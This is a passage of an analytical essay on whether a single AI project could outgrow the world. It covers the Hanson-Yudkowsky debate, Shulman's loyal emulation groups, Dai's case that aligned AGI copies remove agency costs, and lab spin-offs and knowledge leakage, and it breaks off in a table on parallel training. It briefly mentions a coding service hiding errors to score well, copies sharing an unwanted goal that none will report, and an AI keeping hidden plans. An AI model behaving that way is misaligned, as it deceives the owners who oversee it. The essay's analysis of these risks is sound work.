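In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated, in a long series of blog posts, whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts along with some later ones. Hanson thought there was a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful without warning. He took Yudkowsky's estimate to be over 10%.

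### One project against everyone else

Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It keeps the improvements to itself and uses each round to speed up the next, until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's team, which in the 1960s built computer tools for building better computer tools. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have made much difference, because useful tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

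He had made a similar point about trade in a 1999 essay. Small groups become more capable over time whether or not they trade, but those that trade stay far ahead because they can use what everyone else makes. People who imagine the future tend instead to picture self-sufficient units, such as space colonies. Competing firms learn from one another's leaks and share standards, which keeps the winner from getting too far ahead.

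In 2010 Hanson compared minds to cities. He estimated that the New York area held over 30% of the value of all real estate in developed countries in 2002, though the figures he cites give about 27%. Nobody understands in any depth why the city works so well. He thought cities improve by getting many details right, so no planner would find a theory that made one city vastly better than the rest. He expected minds to improve gradually too.

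These arguments are about what a project gives up by working alone. They would hold even if the project had no coordination costs, and they do not rule out a gigantic project that trades with everyone.

Yudkowsky agreed that relying on suppliers limits a project, because a team that buys its chips from Intel can't improve them. But he expected technology to let one group do more and more of the work itself, and he thought races would then become unstable. If a group's researchers were software running 10,000 times as fast as people, a 50-minute lead would equal about a year of work at human speed.

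Yudkowsky also thought that a single mind already has the advantages of an economy without the conflicts. A brain's specialized parts pass work along as if on a production line, and they have no competing interests. He wrote that he would pay other people to do a dozen more things for him if he owed no tax on the transaction and could trust a stranger's honesty and competence as much as his own. Much of that obstacle is agency cost, which a single mind would not have.

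Yudkowsky also thought it would be hard for AIs to trade knowledge. In his example, two AIs that run the same code each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their new thoughts are effectively in different languages until they work out a translation. He gave this as a reason to expect one mind instead of a community, but it also suggests that copies of an AI would need a lot of effort to coordinate once they had begun to learn separately.

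Hanson replied that commercial developers try much harder than visionaries to share standards, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups who share. Later developments have mostly supported him. As Yudkowsky observed, programmers in 2008 could not buy ready-made knowledge and plug it into a new AI. Developers now often start from a trained model that another firm has published, and models of different designs can exchange text. But text conveys only a small part of what a model computes internally, so the problem with the apple has not gone away entirely.

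### An organization staffed by copies of one person

Carl Shulman, who had written guest posts for the debate, considered a case between a single mind and a firm of strangers. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) is about emulations, software that mimics a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work. He called a group of related emulations a "superorganism" if its members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a January 2010 seminar at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the idea to intelligent software in general.

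Such a group could save the state of a worker at her most alert, start a copy from it whenever a short task came up, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. The group could also try different teaching methods on thousands of copies and keep only the best results. Members of a superorganism would accept all this, though workers who cared about their own survival would object.

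Shulman proposed to secure loyalty in much the same way. The group would give copies psychological tests, put them in staged situations, and inspect their software directly. Experience might still change a copy's values, so the group would delete each one after a limited time and replace it with a fresh copy of the tested state. Any number of workers could then cooperate without courts to enforce their agreements. He expected that in an unregulated market, where competition pushed wages down to the cost of running the hardware, even a modest productivity advantage would let such groups outbid everyone else.

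Deleting copies to keep them loyal replaces some agency costs with communication costs. Suppose a copy needs two hours to learn the background to a job. It spends a fifth of its life learning if the group deletes it after ten hours, and half if the group deletes it after four to be surer of its loyalty. Shulman proposed saving a new state once a copy had learned the background and starting later copies from there. The background then has to be learned only once, but the group has to test the new state for loyalty, and the later copies know only what that one copy learned.

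Hanson's reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, concentrates on this weakness. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy with the best average performance may be worse at every task than that task's best specialist. If specialists would produce 110 units where identical copies produce 100, the identical copies produce more only when disputes and monitoring reduce the specialists' output by more than 10 units. Hanson thought that property rights, contracts and trade would get most of the gains from coordination using fewer resources. He noted that the parts of a brain and the members of a small team share values much more closely than the members of a species or nation do, and concluded that emulations might form somewhat larger organizations than humans do but had no particular reason to form one the size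 of a civilization.

He also remarked that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination", but did not say what the other obstacles to coordination were. A reader of his post added that the content of the shared values matters, because copies that all believe the individual comes first will still fight over money.

### Loyal parts and better secrets

Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that bureaucratic inefficiency and agency problems counteract economies of scale in organizations run by humans, and would presumably limit an AI project while humans operated it. An AI system's modules need not have preferences that differ from those of the whole system, so it could avoid many of the agency problems. Bostrom claimed only that an AI might escape some diseconomies of scale, and his reason applies to conflicting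 preferences but not to other causes of bureaucratic inefficiency.

He also argued that an AI with loyal parts could keep secrets better, because competitors would have no disgruntled employees to poach or bribe. It could pursue hidden plans for a long time and keep its discoveries from spreading. This would reduce the leaks that, in Hanson's argument, keep competitors close together. Loyal parts would also have removed the reason for Leslie Groves's need-to-know rule on the Manhattan Project, which failed to stop Klaus Fuchs from leaking secrets.

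On the other hand, an AI workforce is easier to steal. Fuchs could pass on only what he knew, but a thief who copies a model's weights gets every worker in the organization and needs only enough chips to run them.

### Firms that cannot copy themselves

The essayist Gwern Branwen has a different explanation for why no firm takes over. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, he argues that firms meet only two of the three conditions for evolution by natural selection. They vary a great deal, and the bad ones go bankrupt, but they cannot replicate themselves. A division that a firm spins off may have none of the qualities that made the parent successful, and a large firm may not even be able to preserve its own culture as its staff turn over. Good management therefore doesn't accumulate the way good genes do. Gwern thinks that, apart from new technology, the average firm today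 is hardly more efficient than one of fifty years ago.

Yudkowsky had made the same argument in a 2007 post, *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, which stresses that selection adds up over many generations only if offspring inherit traits very faithfully. Suppose a firm is 20% more efficient than its rivals and each firm descended from it inherits half of its parent's lead. The third generation of descendants will be only 2.5% ahead. If each generation passed on 99% of the lead, the third would be 19% ahead. The arithmetic resembles Williamson's model of control loss, with generations in place of layers of managers.

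If Gwern is right, economists can explain why no firm dominates by the fact that nobody can reproduce a good firm, without assuming a cost that rises with size. AI would then be a sharper break with the past, because software can be copied exactly. Gwern gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. Every copy of it plays as well as the original.

Some firms do copy themselves. McDonald's has more than 40,000 restaurants, most of which franchisees run from the same manual. But this seems to work best for simple businesses, as Gwern's explanation would roughly predict. A harder problem is that an AI developer can copy its model's weights exactly, but not its engineers, its contracts with chip suppliers or its judgment about what to build next, at least until AI systems do that work too. Selection also requires differences between copies, so an owner would have to vary them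 on purpose, as Shulman suggested with his teaching experiments.

### Dai's list of costs

*AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) made the most direct case that AI would remove the limit on the size of firms. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who had long written about AI, accepted the usual view that rising coordination costs stop human firms from growing. He then supposed that all of a company's workers were AGIs with intent alignment, meaning that they tried to do what its chief executive wanted. He argued that such a company would avoid almost all internal coordination costs and could grow much bigger.

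By this he meant the costs that come from differences in values. Dai's post only names them, so the examples below are illustrations.

| Cost | Among people | Among copies that share one goal |
|---|---|---|
| Principal-agent problems | A division head pads her budget | She gains nothing by it |
| Monitoring and auditing | Auditors look for fraud and mistakes | Auditors look only for mistakes |
| "Market for lemons" | Buyers who fear a bad used car offer too little for a good one, so owners of good cars stop selling | The seller describes the car truthfully |
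| Lost trades from private information | A buyer hides how much he would pay | The buyer says what the product is worth to him |
| Costly signaling | An employee stays late to look committed | Nobody doubts her commitment |
| Bad equilibria | Two departments hoard staff because each expects the other to | Both release the staff they don't need |
| Office politics, as in the book *Moral Mazes* | Managers arrange for someone else to take the blame | They report what went wrong |

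Dai explained lost trades with the case of a monopolist who doesn't know what each customer would pay. Suppose a product costs \$2 to make and three customers value it at \$10, \$7 and \$4. The best single price is \$7, which earns \$10 profit from two sales. The third customer goes without, although he values the product at twice its cost. The seller could charge each customer a different price if they told the truth, but they would all understate what the product is worth to them. Copies with one shared goal have no reason to lie, so all three sales go ahead. Monopolies in different industries could gain similarly by merging and supplying one another at cost. On efficiency grounds alone, Dai could not see why copies of one AGI shouldn't control everything.

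Dai thought that organizations of AGIs could grow larger than Shulman's groups of emulations. Emulations face the trade-off Hanson described, because the best worker for each task will be a different person with different values. An AGI copy could specialize and, Dai thought, probably keep its original values. His argument depends heavily on this, and evidence on whether real copies stay loyal came only in 2026, from agents working inside the laboratories.

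Dai's argument also depends on the copies agreeing both with one another and with the person in charge. Agreement among the copies does not guarantee agreement with their owner. If a training error gave every copy the same unwanted goal, the copies would still cooperate with one another, but their owner would have an agency problem with the entire workforce and no honest copy to warn him.

### Shah's objection

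Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drafted a summary of Dai's post for his newsletter, and the two discussed it in the comments. Shah found the argument quite compelling for human-level, intent-aligned systems, but noted that they would still face problems from having different information. Dai first took this to mean the problem, studied by economists, of people hiding what they know, which copies could solve by asking each other. If Shah instead meant the technical cost of spreading information among the copies, Dai expected that to be much smaller.

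Shah did mean that, and he proposed calling it "communication costs". When he had worked in large companies, his difficulty had been understanding the company's plan, which was extremely large and complex to the extent that it had one, rather than wanting something different from the company. Explaining the full plan to everyone might be so expensive that it was most efficient to leave people only partly informed, even if they were all aligned. Williamson had described much the same loss in 1967, among subordinates who fully shared their superiors' objectives. Shah added that different parts of the organization might also be good at different things.

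Neither Dai nor Shah had measured either kind of cost. Still, the average-cost curve given earlier, $F/q + c + kq$, shows how small communication cost would have to be for Dai's conclusion to follow directly. Let $k = k_a + k_m$, where $k_a$ comes from agency cost and $k_m$ from communication cost. If shared goals remove $k_a$ and nothing else changes, the cheapest size grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{\frac{k_a+k_m}{k_m}}$$

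If agency makes up 90% of $k$, the firm roughly triples in size. A firm that starts with Amazon's share of world output would reach half of world output only if agency made up about 99.996% of $k$. If cost rises only with the logarithm of size, about 99.4% is enough. On this reasoning, one project would stay well short of dominance even if communication made up only a small share of the total cost.

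### Separate divisions under a light center

Dai's reply doesn't depend on these proportions. A company with fully aligned managers could adopt what Hanson called the "divisions" model. Each division works like a separate company, and a chief executive looks for the rare cases where coordinating them would add value. For example, the chief executive might get them to charge one another efficient prices instead of the most profitable ones. Nobody has to learn the whole plan. If the center steps in only when it helps, communication costs reduce the gain from merging but can't turn it into a loss.

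This is Williamson's puzzle of selective intervention. His answer, that managers would fear for their profits, seems not to apply to managers who share headquarters' goals. These managers would also be close to the kind Lange and Lerner wanted for socialism, because nobody would have to check their cost figures.

Shah saw a different disadvantage in a single company, though he guessed that it was small. Separate companies compete, and their failures give the rest of the economy useful information, whereas the divisions of one company survive or fail together. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, so the center could close any division whose losses exceeded its value to the rest of the company. He admitted that this value might be tricky to judge. Shah said he had been imagining that each division would become a monopoly in its field, leaving the company with no alternative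 to an inefficient one, but he wasn't sure that this would happen.

The judgment seems harder than either of them allowed, because efficient internal prices make a division's accounts less informative. Suppose a division spends \$1 billion training a model and then \$2 serving each batch of requests. The efficient internal price is \$2 per batch, and at that price the division loses \$1 billion however useful the model is. The chief executive cannot tell from the accounts whether to close the division, so she has to find out what the model is worth to every other division, which is the kind of information Shah thought would be expensive to communicate. If the company had absorbed the whole economy, she would also have no outside prices to guide her.

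Gwern's essay gives a reason to think this loss could be serious. He regards bankruptcy as a slow and wasteful form of feedback, since it gives a single bit of information about millions of decisions, but one that a mistaken planner can't evade. Planning inside a firm is faster, but it can go badly wrong without anybody noticing. A project with no rivals would have no outside test to correct its planners, even if they were all loyal.

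By the end of the discussion, Shah said he was more convinced of Dai's view that principal-agent problems were significantly larger than the others. Dai had pointed him to Hanson's list of ways in which firms are inefficient, nearly all of which seemed to Dai to come from differing values. Canbäck's results for manufacturers give this view some support, although his measure of communication was weak. Dai still had some doubt because of Hanson's remark about perfect value matching. He had looked for the other factors Hanson had in mind and had asked him about them, but got no answer.

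### Many services instead of one agent

The exchange also covered an alternative from the engineer Eric Drexler, who expected advanced AI to take the form of many services, each built for a particular task. Shah thought Dai's argument would not apply to these services, because they would probably have principal-agent problems with one another. Dai agreed, and saw this as a competitive reason to replace the services with copies of one AGI. He expected a single self-improving agent to progress faster than a collection of services with the same resources, because the services would lose effort to agency costs during the research. Shah agreed that this competitive pressure existed, but said he took services seriously mainly because they seemed technically easier to build.

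The size of these agency costs would depend on how developers train and own the services. A coding service that earns high scores by hiding its errors creates an agency cost for the testing service that relies on it, even though neither has ambitions. If a single developer trains both services to report their mistakes, the agency cost might be very small. Specialization does not by itself produce conflicting goals, so the advantage Dai sees in a single agent could be large or small.

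### Whether states would centralize

Dai's post ends with a prediction that some countries, foreseeing the efficiency of a single AGI, might nationalize all their productive resources and put them under its control as soon as they could. The AGI might answer to a supreme leader or to a small, close-knit group. Other countries would then have to follow or fall behind. Shulman had made a similar argument about emulations. He thought a country could regulate superorganisms, but that if the economy doubled every few weeks, a less regulated rival might quickly gain most of the world's economic and military power.

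Shah doubted that companies would get that far, because institutions already stop them from gaining too much power. He thought a government might, and worried mainly about one that escaped its voters' control, for example by using AI propaganda to win every election. Dai replied that countries limit monopolies partly because monopolies are inefficient, and that this reason would disappear if a merged company run by AGIs were more efficient than a competitive market. He understood American law to forbid mergers that reduce competition, and thought it might not cover a merger between monopolies in unrelated industries. Shah guessed that courts would apply the spirit of the law, but said he would want to ask a lawyer. Dai later accepted that people's fear of concentrated power would also keep such laws in place in some countries.

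They disagreed most about what would force countries to centralize. Dai recalled that when it seemed the Soviet economy might overtake the West's, many people in the West supported central planning. He conceded that this was also a warning against predicting the future from theory, as he was doing himself. Shah agreed that direct military competition would create pressure, but without it he couldn't see what would make a less efficient country disappear. Voters might replace its government, but then governments would be competing to please voters. Dai suggested that countries were ultimately competing for influence over the distant future. Shah answered that this would motivate governments only if they thought that far ahead, considered this argument and were confident enough to act on it. Dai then turned instead to more immediate motives, such as prestige, diplomatic and military power,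 and the ambitions of governments that were already authoritarian.

Shah's doubt seems stronger given the likely size of the advantage. Most of the savings on Dai's list happen only once. If a country with 15% of world output merged all its firms and became 20% more productive, its share would rise to only about 17.5%. To pass half, its output would have to grow 5.7-fold relative to everyone else's. That would take about 88 years if the country gained 2% a year on the rest of the world and 18 years if it gained 10%. For centralization to force other countries to respond within a few years, it would have to greatly raise the country's growth rate. Shulman assumed that growth would be that fast, and Dai thought that a single AGI would improve itself faster than its rivals, but neither showed that loyal copies would be enough to cause such growth.

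## Staff who leave leading laboratories and found rivals (1957–2026)

Unlike Dai's loyal copies, the people who build AI systems sometimes resign. The pattern predates the AI industry. In 1957 eight researchers left the laboratory of William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, because they disliked how he ran it and thought he cared too little about products. The laboratory never recovered. The eight wanted to stay together, but Computer History Wiki's *Fairchild Semiconductor* reports that no existing company was interested until Sherman Fairchild, the founder of a camera and instrument maker, agreed to set up a subsidiary for them. The Computer History Museum's *Fairchild Semiconductor* records that by the end of 1961 the subsidiary was the largest American producer of high-performance silicon transistors.

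Fairchild then lost its own people in the same way. More than 30 semiconductor startups appeared on the San Francisco Peninsula in the 1960s, and the Computer History Museum traces most of them to Fairchild. Gordon Moore and Robert Noyce, two of the original eight, left in 1968 to found Intel. A 1986 chart linked 126 companies to Fairchild, though the museum notes that many of Fairchild's offshoots failed.

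A leading firm loses ground this way only if its knowledge sits in people, those people are free to go, and somebody will fund them. Part of this cost rises with size. Suppose $N$ people know a valuable method and each has a chance $p$ of leaving for a rival in a given year. The chance that at least one of them goes is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If $p$ is 5%, the probability is 40% for ten people and more than 99% for a hundred. The formula treats departures as independent, although the Shockley eight left together, and it assumes that one person can take the whole method with them. A firm can keep $N$ small by telling fewer people the method, as Leslie Groves did on the Manhattan Project, but then its staff know less about one another's work.

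### Why people are free to leave, and why they do

Many employers ask staff to sign a non-compete agreement, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, argued that the law on these agreements helps explain why Silicon Valley overtook Route 128, the technology district around Boston. Massachusetts courts enforced them, while California's generally did not because the state's business code voids "every contract by which anyone is restrained from engaging in a lawful profession". The San Francisco Fed, following Gilson, says this law developed largely through historical accident, and adds that free movement may make a region more innovative while working against the interests of individual firms.

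The political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian had credited Silicon Valley's culture instead. Gilson suggested that the legal difference may have come first, according to an article on Stanford Law School's website. Comparing two regions isn't enough to show which explanation is right, particularly because many of the Boston firms made minicomputers, which personal computers later displaced. But the law does make leaving easier, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco.

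The economist Steven Klepper studied where the founders of American car, tire and semiconductor companies had previously worked. He found that the most successful firms produced the most spin-offs, and that these spin-offs tended to do better than other new companies. Many founders had left after a disagreement. In a 2010 model by Klepper and Peter Thompson, colleagues who all want the firm to succeed can still disagree because they see different evidence about what it should do, and someone whose view ends up far enough from the management's leaves. On this account, spin-offs happen partly because it is hard for colleagues to share everything they know. AI copies with shared goals could also reach different conclusions after learning different things, although they would need somebody else's chips to set up a rival.

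Klepper's work on the car industry also shows that spin-offs don't always keep an industry competitive. The United States had more than 200 carmakers in 1909, many of them founded by people who had left other carmakers. By the 1930s General Motors, Ford and Chrysler made more than 80% of American cars. Klepper argued that a large firm could spread the cost of research over more cars, so new companies eventually found it too hard to catch up. The cost of training AI models holds back new companies in much the same way.

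### The AI spin-offs

A spin-off lab is a new AI developer founded by staff who left an established one. The most successful so far is Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left in late 2020 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues after disagreements about the company's direction and its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic in 2021 and raised \$124 million in their first funding round. About three years later, its model Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's long run at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. By August 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue rate was above \$65 billion, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026).

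Many others have tried since. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 new research labs in two years, which raised \$23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product. Radical Ventures, an investor in such labs, counts more than 40 over three years, with \$40 billion in funding. The table lists some of the best-known spin-offs. Most of the sums for those launched in 2025 and 2026 come from AESOP Academy (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report.

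| Lab and year of launch | Founders and former employer | Reported funding | What it built or set out to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI | \$124 million (first round) | Claude |
| Character.AI, 2021 | Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, Google | About \$190 million | Chatbots; both founders returned to Google in 2024 |
| Inflection AI, 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, DeepMind, with the investor Reid Hoffman | About \$1.5 billion | A chatbot; Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff in 2024 |
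| Safe Superintelligence, 2024 | Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, with two partners | \$8 billion | Safe superintelligence, its only planned product |
| Thinking Machines Lab, 2025 | Mira Murati and colleagues, OpenAI | About \$2 billion | Tinker, a tool for customizing models |
| Periodic Labs, 2025 | Researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind | \$300 million | AI for scientific discovery |
| Ricursive Intelligence, 2025 | Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, Google | \$335 million | AI for chip design |
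| Humans&, 2026 | Researchers from Anthropic and xAI | \$480 million | AI that helps people work together |
| AMI Labs, 2026 | Yann LeCun, Meta | \$1 billion | World models |
| Ineffable Intelligence, 2026 | David Silver, Google DeepMind | \$1.1 billion | AI that learns from its own experience |
| Discovery Loop, 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, Google | \$1.2 billion | AI that automates research |

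Only some of these labs are trying to beat their founders' old employers at the same task. Others are building world models, which approximate the physics of how objects and people interact. Some researchers consider these models key to building robots, according to Palazzolo and Hornstein in *Startup Founded by Ex-Nvidia Researcher Among New World Models Endeavors*. Other staff leave to start companies that don't compete directly with their old laboratory, although the laboratory still loses their skills. Sunil (2026) reports in *Former OpenAI chief product officer seeks a valuation* that Kevin Weil, OpenAI's former chief product officer, was seeking a valuation of at least \$750 million for a science startup. Dina (2026) reports in *Miles Wang leaves OpenAI for a $2bn AI drug startup* that Wang, an OpenAI researcher, was in talks to raise \$200 million for drug discovery.

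A spin-off can quickly lose its own staff, because the freedom to leave that lets people found a rival also lets their old employer hire them back. Two of Murati's co-founders at Thinking Machines, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI in January 2026 along with Sam Schoenholz, another early member of the team. Fortune (2026) reported within days that at least two more researchers were leaving, one of them for OpenAI, and took this as a sign that new general-purpose labs struggle to compete with established ones.

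### How much of a lead departures cost

Epoch AI's figures suggest that no laboratory now stays ahead for long. GPT-4 topped its index for about a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

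These numbers are counts of models, so a company that replaces its own best model adds to the turnover without losing the lead. Using Epoch AI's data, the data visualization organization Globaia counts 12 times since GPT-4's release that the lead passed from one laboratory to another. Some of the margins were tiny. In Epoch AI's July 2026 table, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, each with an uncertainty range more than ten points wide. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 0.3-point gap equals about a week of progress. The index also leaves out models that a laboratory keeps to itself.

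It is hard to say how much of this closeness comes from people leaving. Without Anthropic there would be one fewer company at the top, but OpenAI and Google would still be competing. Anthropic also took three years to get there, and by then much of what its founders had learned at OpenAI was probably out of date. They mainly took with them the ability to make further discoveries. A spin-off therefore seems a slow check on a leader, and might come too late if AI progress sped up as much as Yudkowsky expected. A researcher who joins an existing rival can pass on knowledge much faster, because the rival already has the chips to use it.

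Chinese developers provide a rough comparison, since few of them began as spin-offs of American laboratories. Fortune noted that they don't compete with those laboratories for the same talent. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Chinese developers stayed that close with far less computing power. So even if nobody left an American laboratory for a competitor, its rivals might well stay within a year of it, provided they could still learn from it in other ways. The comparison is imperfect because some Chinese researchers have studied or worked in the United States.

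Open-weight models give another measure of how fast capability spreads. Their developers publish the trained weights, so anyone with enough chips can run them. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have trailed the best closed models by four months on average, or 8 points on the index. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI was three months and 7 points. The months and the points don't match very well, because at 14 points a year a gap of 8 points is worth

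$$\frac{8}{14}\times 12 \approx 7 \text{ months}$$

The figure of four months may understate the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of furniture assembly, though the two figures need not agree exactly because progress comes in jumps.

The lag can also differ between an overall index and the abilities that matter most. In May 2026 Dario Amodei put China six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts his estimate with the release, ten weeks later, of a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot that rivaled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Amodei could still be right, since a model can do well on general benchmarks and lag in hacking.

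### Other ways that knowledge gets out

Publication can help rivals even when nobody leaves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. All eight authors later left Google. Banning only publication or only departures would not have kept both the design secret and the researchers at Google.

Sometimes a rival needs only to know that something is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) cites AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months of its release. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using several times less computing. Outsiders cannot easily tell imitation from independent discovery in such cases, because two teams may already have been working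 on the same idea.

A developer can also train its model on answers generated by a rival's model, a practice often called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. According to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distill DeepSeek's R1 model, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude. The results get worse as the new model gets smaller. On AIME, a mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation could make a tenfold gap in computing several times smaller, but not close it. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* agrees that distillation doesn't fully explain China's success with open models, and expects enforcement to make distillation slower and more expensive.

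Staff who leave to found a rival can also steal from their old employer. In January 2026 a federal jury in California convicted a former Google engineer of stealing files about the company's AI chips and the software that runs them. He had copied the files while setting up his own company in China. California's rule on non-compete agreements did not protect him, because it lets people take their skills to a new employer but not their old employer's documents.

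Knowledge moves in both directions along most of these routes. Epoch AI points out that leaders can copy followers, especially when the followers publish their weights, and that researchers also move from poorer laboratories to richer ones. If knowledge spreads evenly, all the laboratories improve but their ranking stays the same.

### What holds people and knowledge in place

The price of computing is the most obvious obstacle for a new laboratory, although \$1 billion buys more than one might expect. Suppose Discovery Loop spent its \$1.2 billion in the way Berg and Ho assumed for a national project, with 80% going on hardware at 2025 prices and a training run of 100 days. The run would use

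$$0.8 \times (1.2\times10^{9}) \times (2.2\times10^{10}) \times (8.64\times10^{6}) \times 0.4 \times 2 \approx 1.5\times10^{26}$$

operations. That is about seven times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 and twice its speculative estimate for GPT-5, but less than a third of its estimate for xAI's Grok 4.

However, the founders would have to get everything right the first time. Epoch AI found that laboratories use most of their computing power for experiments, and a company that had spent its money on one training run could afford few of them. By the time it finished, its competitors would have moved on. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch AI doubts that cleverness or copying can make up for a gap that large.

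Pay also discourages staff from leaving. Laboratories give them shares that vest, meaning that employees receive them in stages and lose the rest if they leave early. Suppose a researcher has \$10 million still to vest, and investors offer her 2% of a new lab that they value at \$1 billion. Her stake would be worth \$20 million on paper, so if money is all she cares about, she should leave only if she thinks the new lab has better than an even chance of living up to that value. Once her old shares have vested and she has sold them, they no longer give her a reason to stay. Founders and investors told CNBC that senior researchers were leaving because laboratories racing for benchmark scores no longer gave them time for speculative ideas. Unvested shares may not be enough to keep a researcher who wants to leave for that reason.

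Outside California, an employer can also make departing staff wait before they join or found a rival. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind bound some of its British staff to non-compete agreements of up to a year and paid them during that time. A year is longer than the average lag of the Chinese models, so much of what those people knew would be public or obsolete by the time they could use it. The company still loses their labor while it pays them.

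A large company can also pay to bring back researchers who have left, or invest in their new companies. Google reportedly paid \$2.7 billion in 2024 for a license to Character.AI's technology, in a deal that brought Shazeer and De Freitas back. UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google’s former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion* lists Alphabet, Google's parent company, among Discovery Loop's backers. Alphabet therefore has a stake in whatever the four researchers, who were among Google's most important, build after leaving. Neither side has published the terms that determine whether the stake gives Alphabet any control.

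AI could end such departures because, as Bostrom noted, a project run by AI would have no staff for competitors to poach. AI systems already do a growing share of the laboratories' research. But the same systems also make it easier to leave and found a rival, because a small team can now do more. Discovery Loop has 43 employees and says its agents have completed more than 5,000 cycles of improving its models and infrastructure. According to Inc. Russia, Dean claims that on some measures the company's staff are at least ten times as productive as in the organizations where the team worked before. Nobody outside the company seems to have checked this.

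Once AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, the outcome may depend on who has access to the best ones. Somebody who leaves OpenAI today can still pay to use its models. If OpenAI kept its best models for its own research, she would have to rely on a competitor's or on open-weight ones, and would start several months behind. Epoch AI expects that leading companies will gain more from automated research over the next few years, and that this could widen their lead in capability even if their lead in computing stayed the same.

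### What would show that this route is closing

If new spin-offs stopped reaching the frontier, that would suggest that staff departures had become a weaker check on a leading lab. Radical Ventures cites OpenAI and Anthropic as proof that a new team can reach the frontier, but Anthropic, the younger of the two, was founded in 2021. Anthropic took about three years, so Safe Superintelligence would match its pace by reaching the frontier in mid-2027, and Discovery Loop by doing so in 2029. It is too early to say that the labs founded from 2024 to 2026 have failed. If all of them were still far behind by 2030 after raising tens of billions of dollars, departures would look like a much weaker check than they did in Anthropic's case.

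Changes in funding should give an earlier warning, because investors would become less willing to back general-purpose labs and more departing staff would go into fields like drug discovery. Investors are still keen to fund new labs, and not only those run by famous researchers. Flapping Airplanes, whose founders included two Stanford doctoral students and nobody from a leading laboratory, raised \$1 billion at a reported valuation of \$6 billion, according to UA.News' *AI startup Flapping Airplanes raises $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation*.

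A longer lag for Chinese and open-weight models would suggest that the other routes were closing too. The rise from three months to four in Epoch AI's estimates is too small to be strong evidence of this. A lag that stayed above 14 months, the longest Chinese gap since 2023, would be stronger evidence. But if a leader stopped releasing its best models, the lag between released models could stay the same while the real lag grew. Outsiders would then need to know what the laboratory was running internally, and whether the people who left it could still build something comparable.

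## How large one training or inference system can be (2022–2026)

Even a laboratory that kept all its staff and secrets could be limited by its hardware. The largest training runs split one calculation across tens of thousands of chips or more, and the chips have to keep exchanging results. Each extra chip adds computing power, but also more data to move and another part that can break. Because chips have no goals of their own, they create communication costs but no agency costs.

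### Dividing one run among many chips

A language model is made of layers of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each training step, the model makes predictions about a batch of text, and an algorithm calculates how to change every parameter to improve the predictions. Engineers call this set of changes the gradient. The chips apply it and move on to the next batch.

The largest models don't fit on one chip, and one chip would take far too long to process the training text. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) describes four ways to divide the work among chips, which developers usually combine.

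| Method | What engineers divide | When chips exchange results |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch; each group of chips holds a whole copy of the model | Once per step, to average the gradients |
| Tensor parallelism | The matrices inside each layer | Several times in every layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | The layers | When text passes from one chip's layers to the next chip's |
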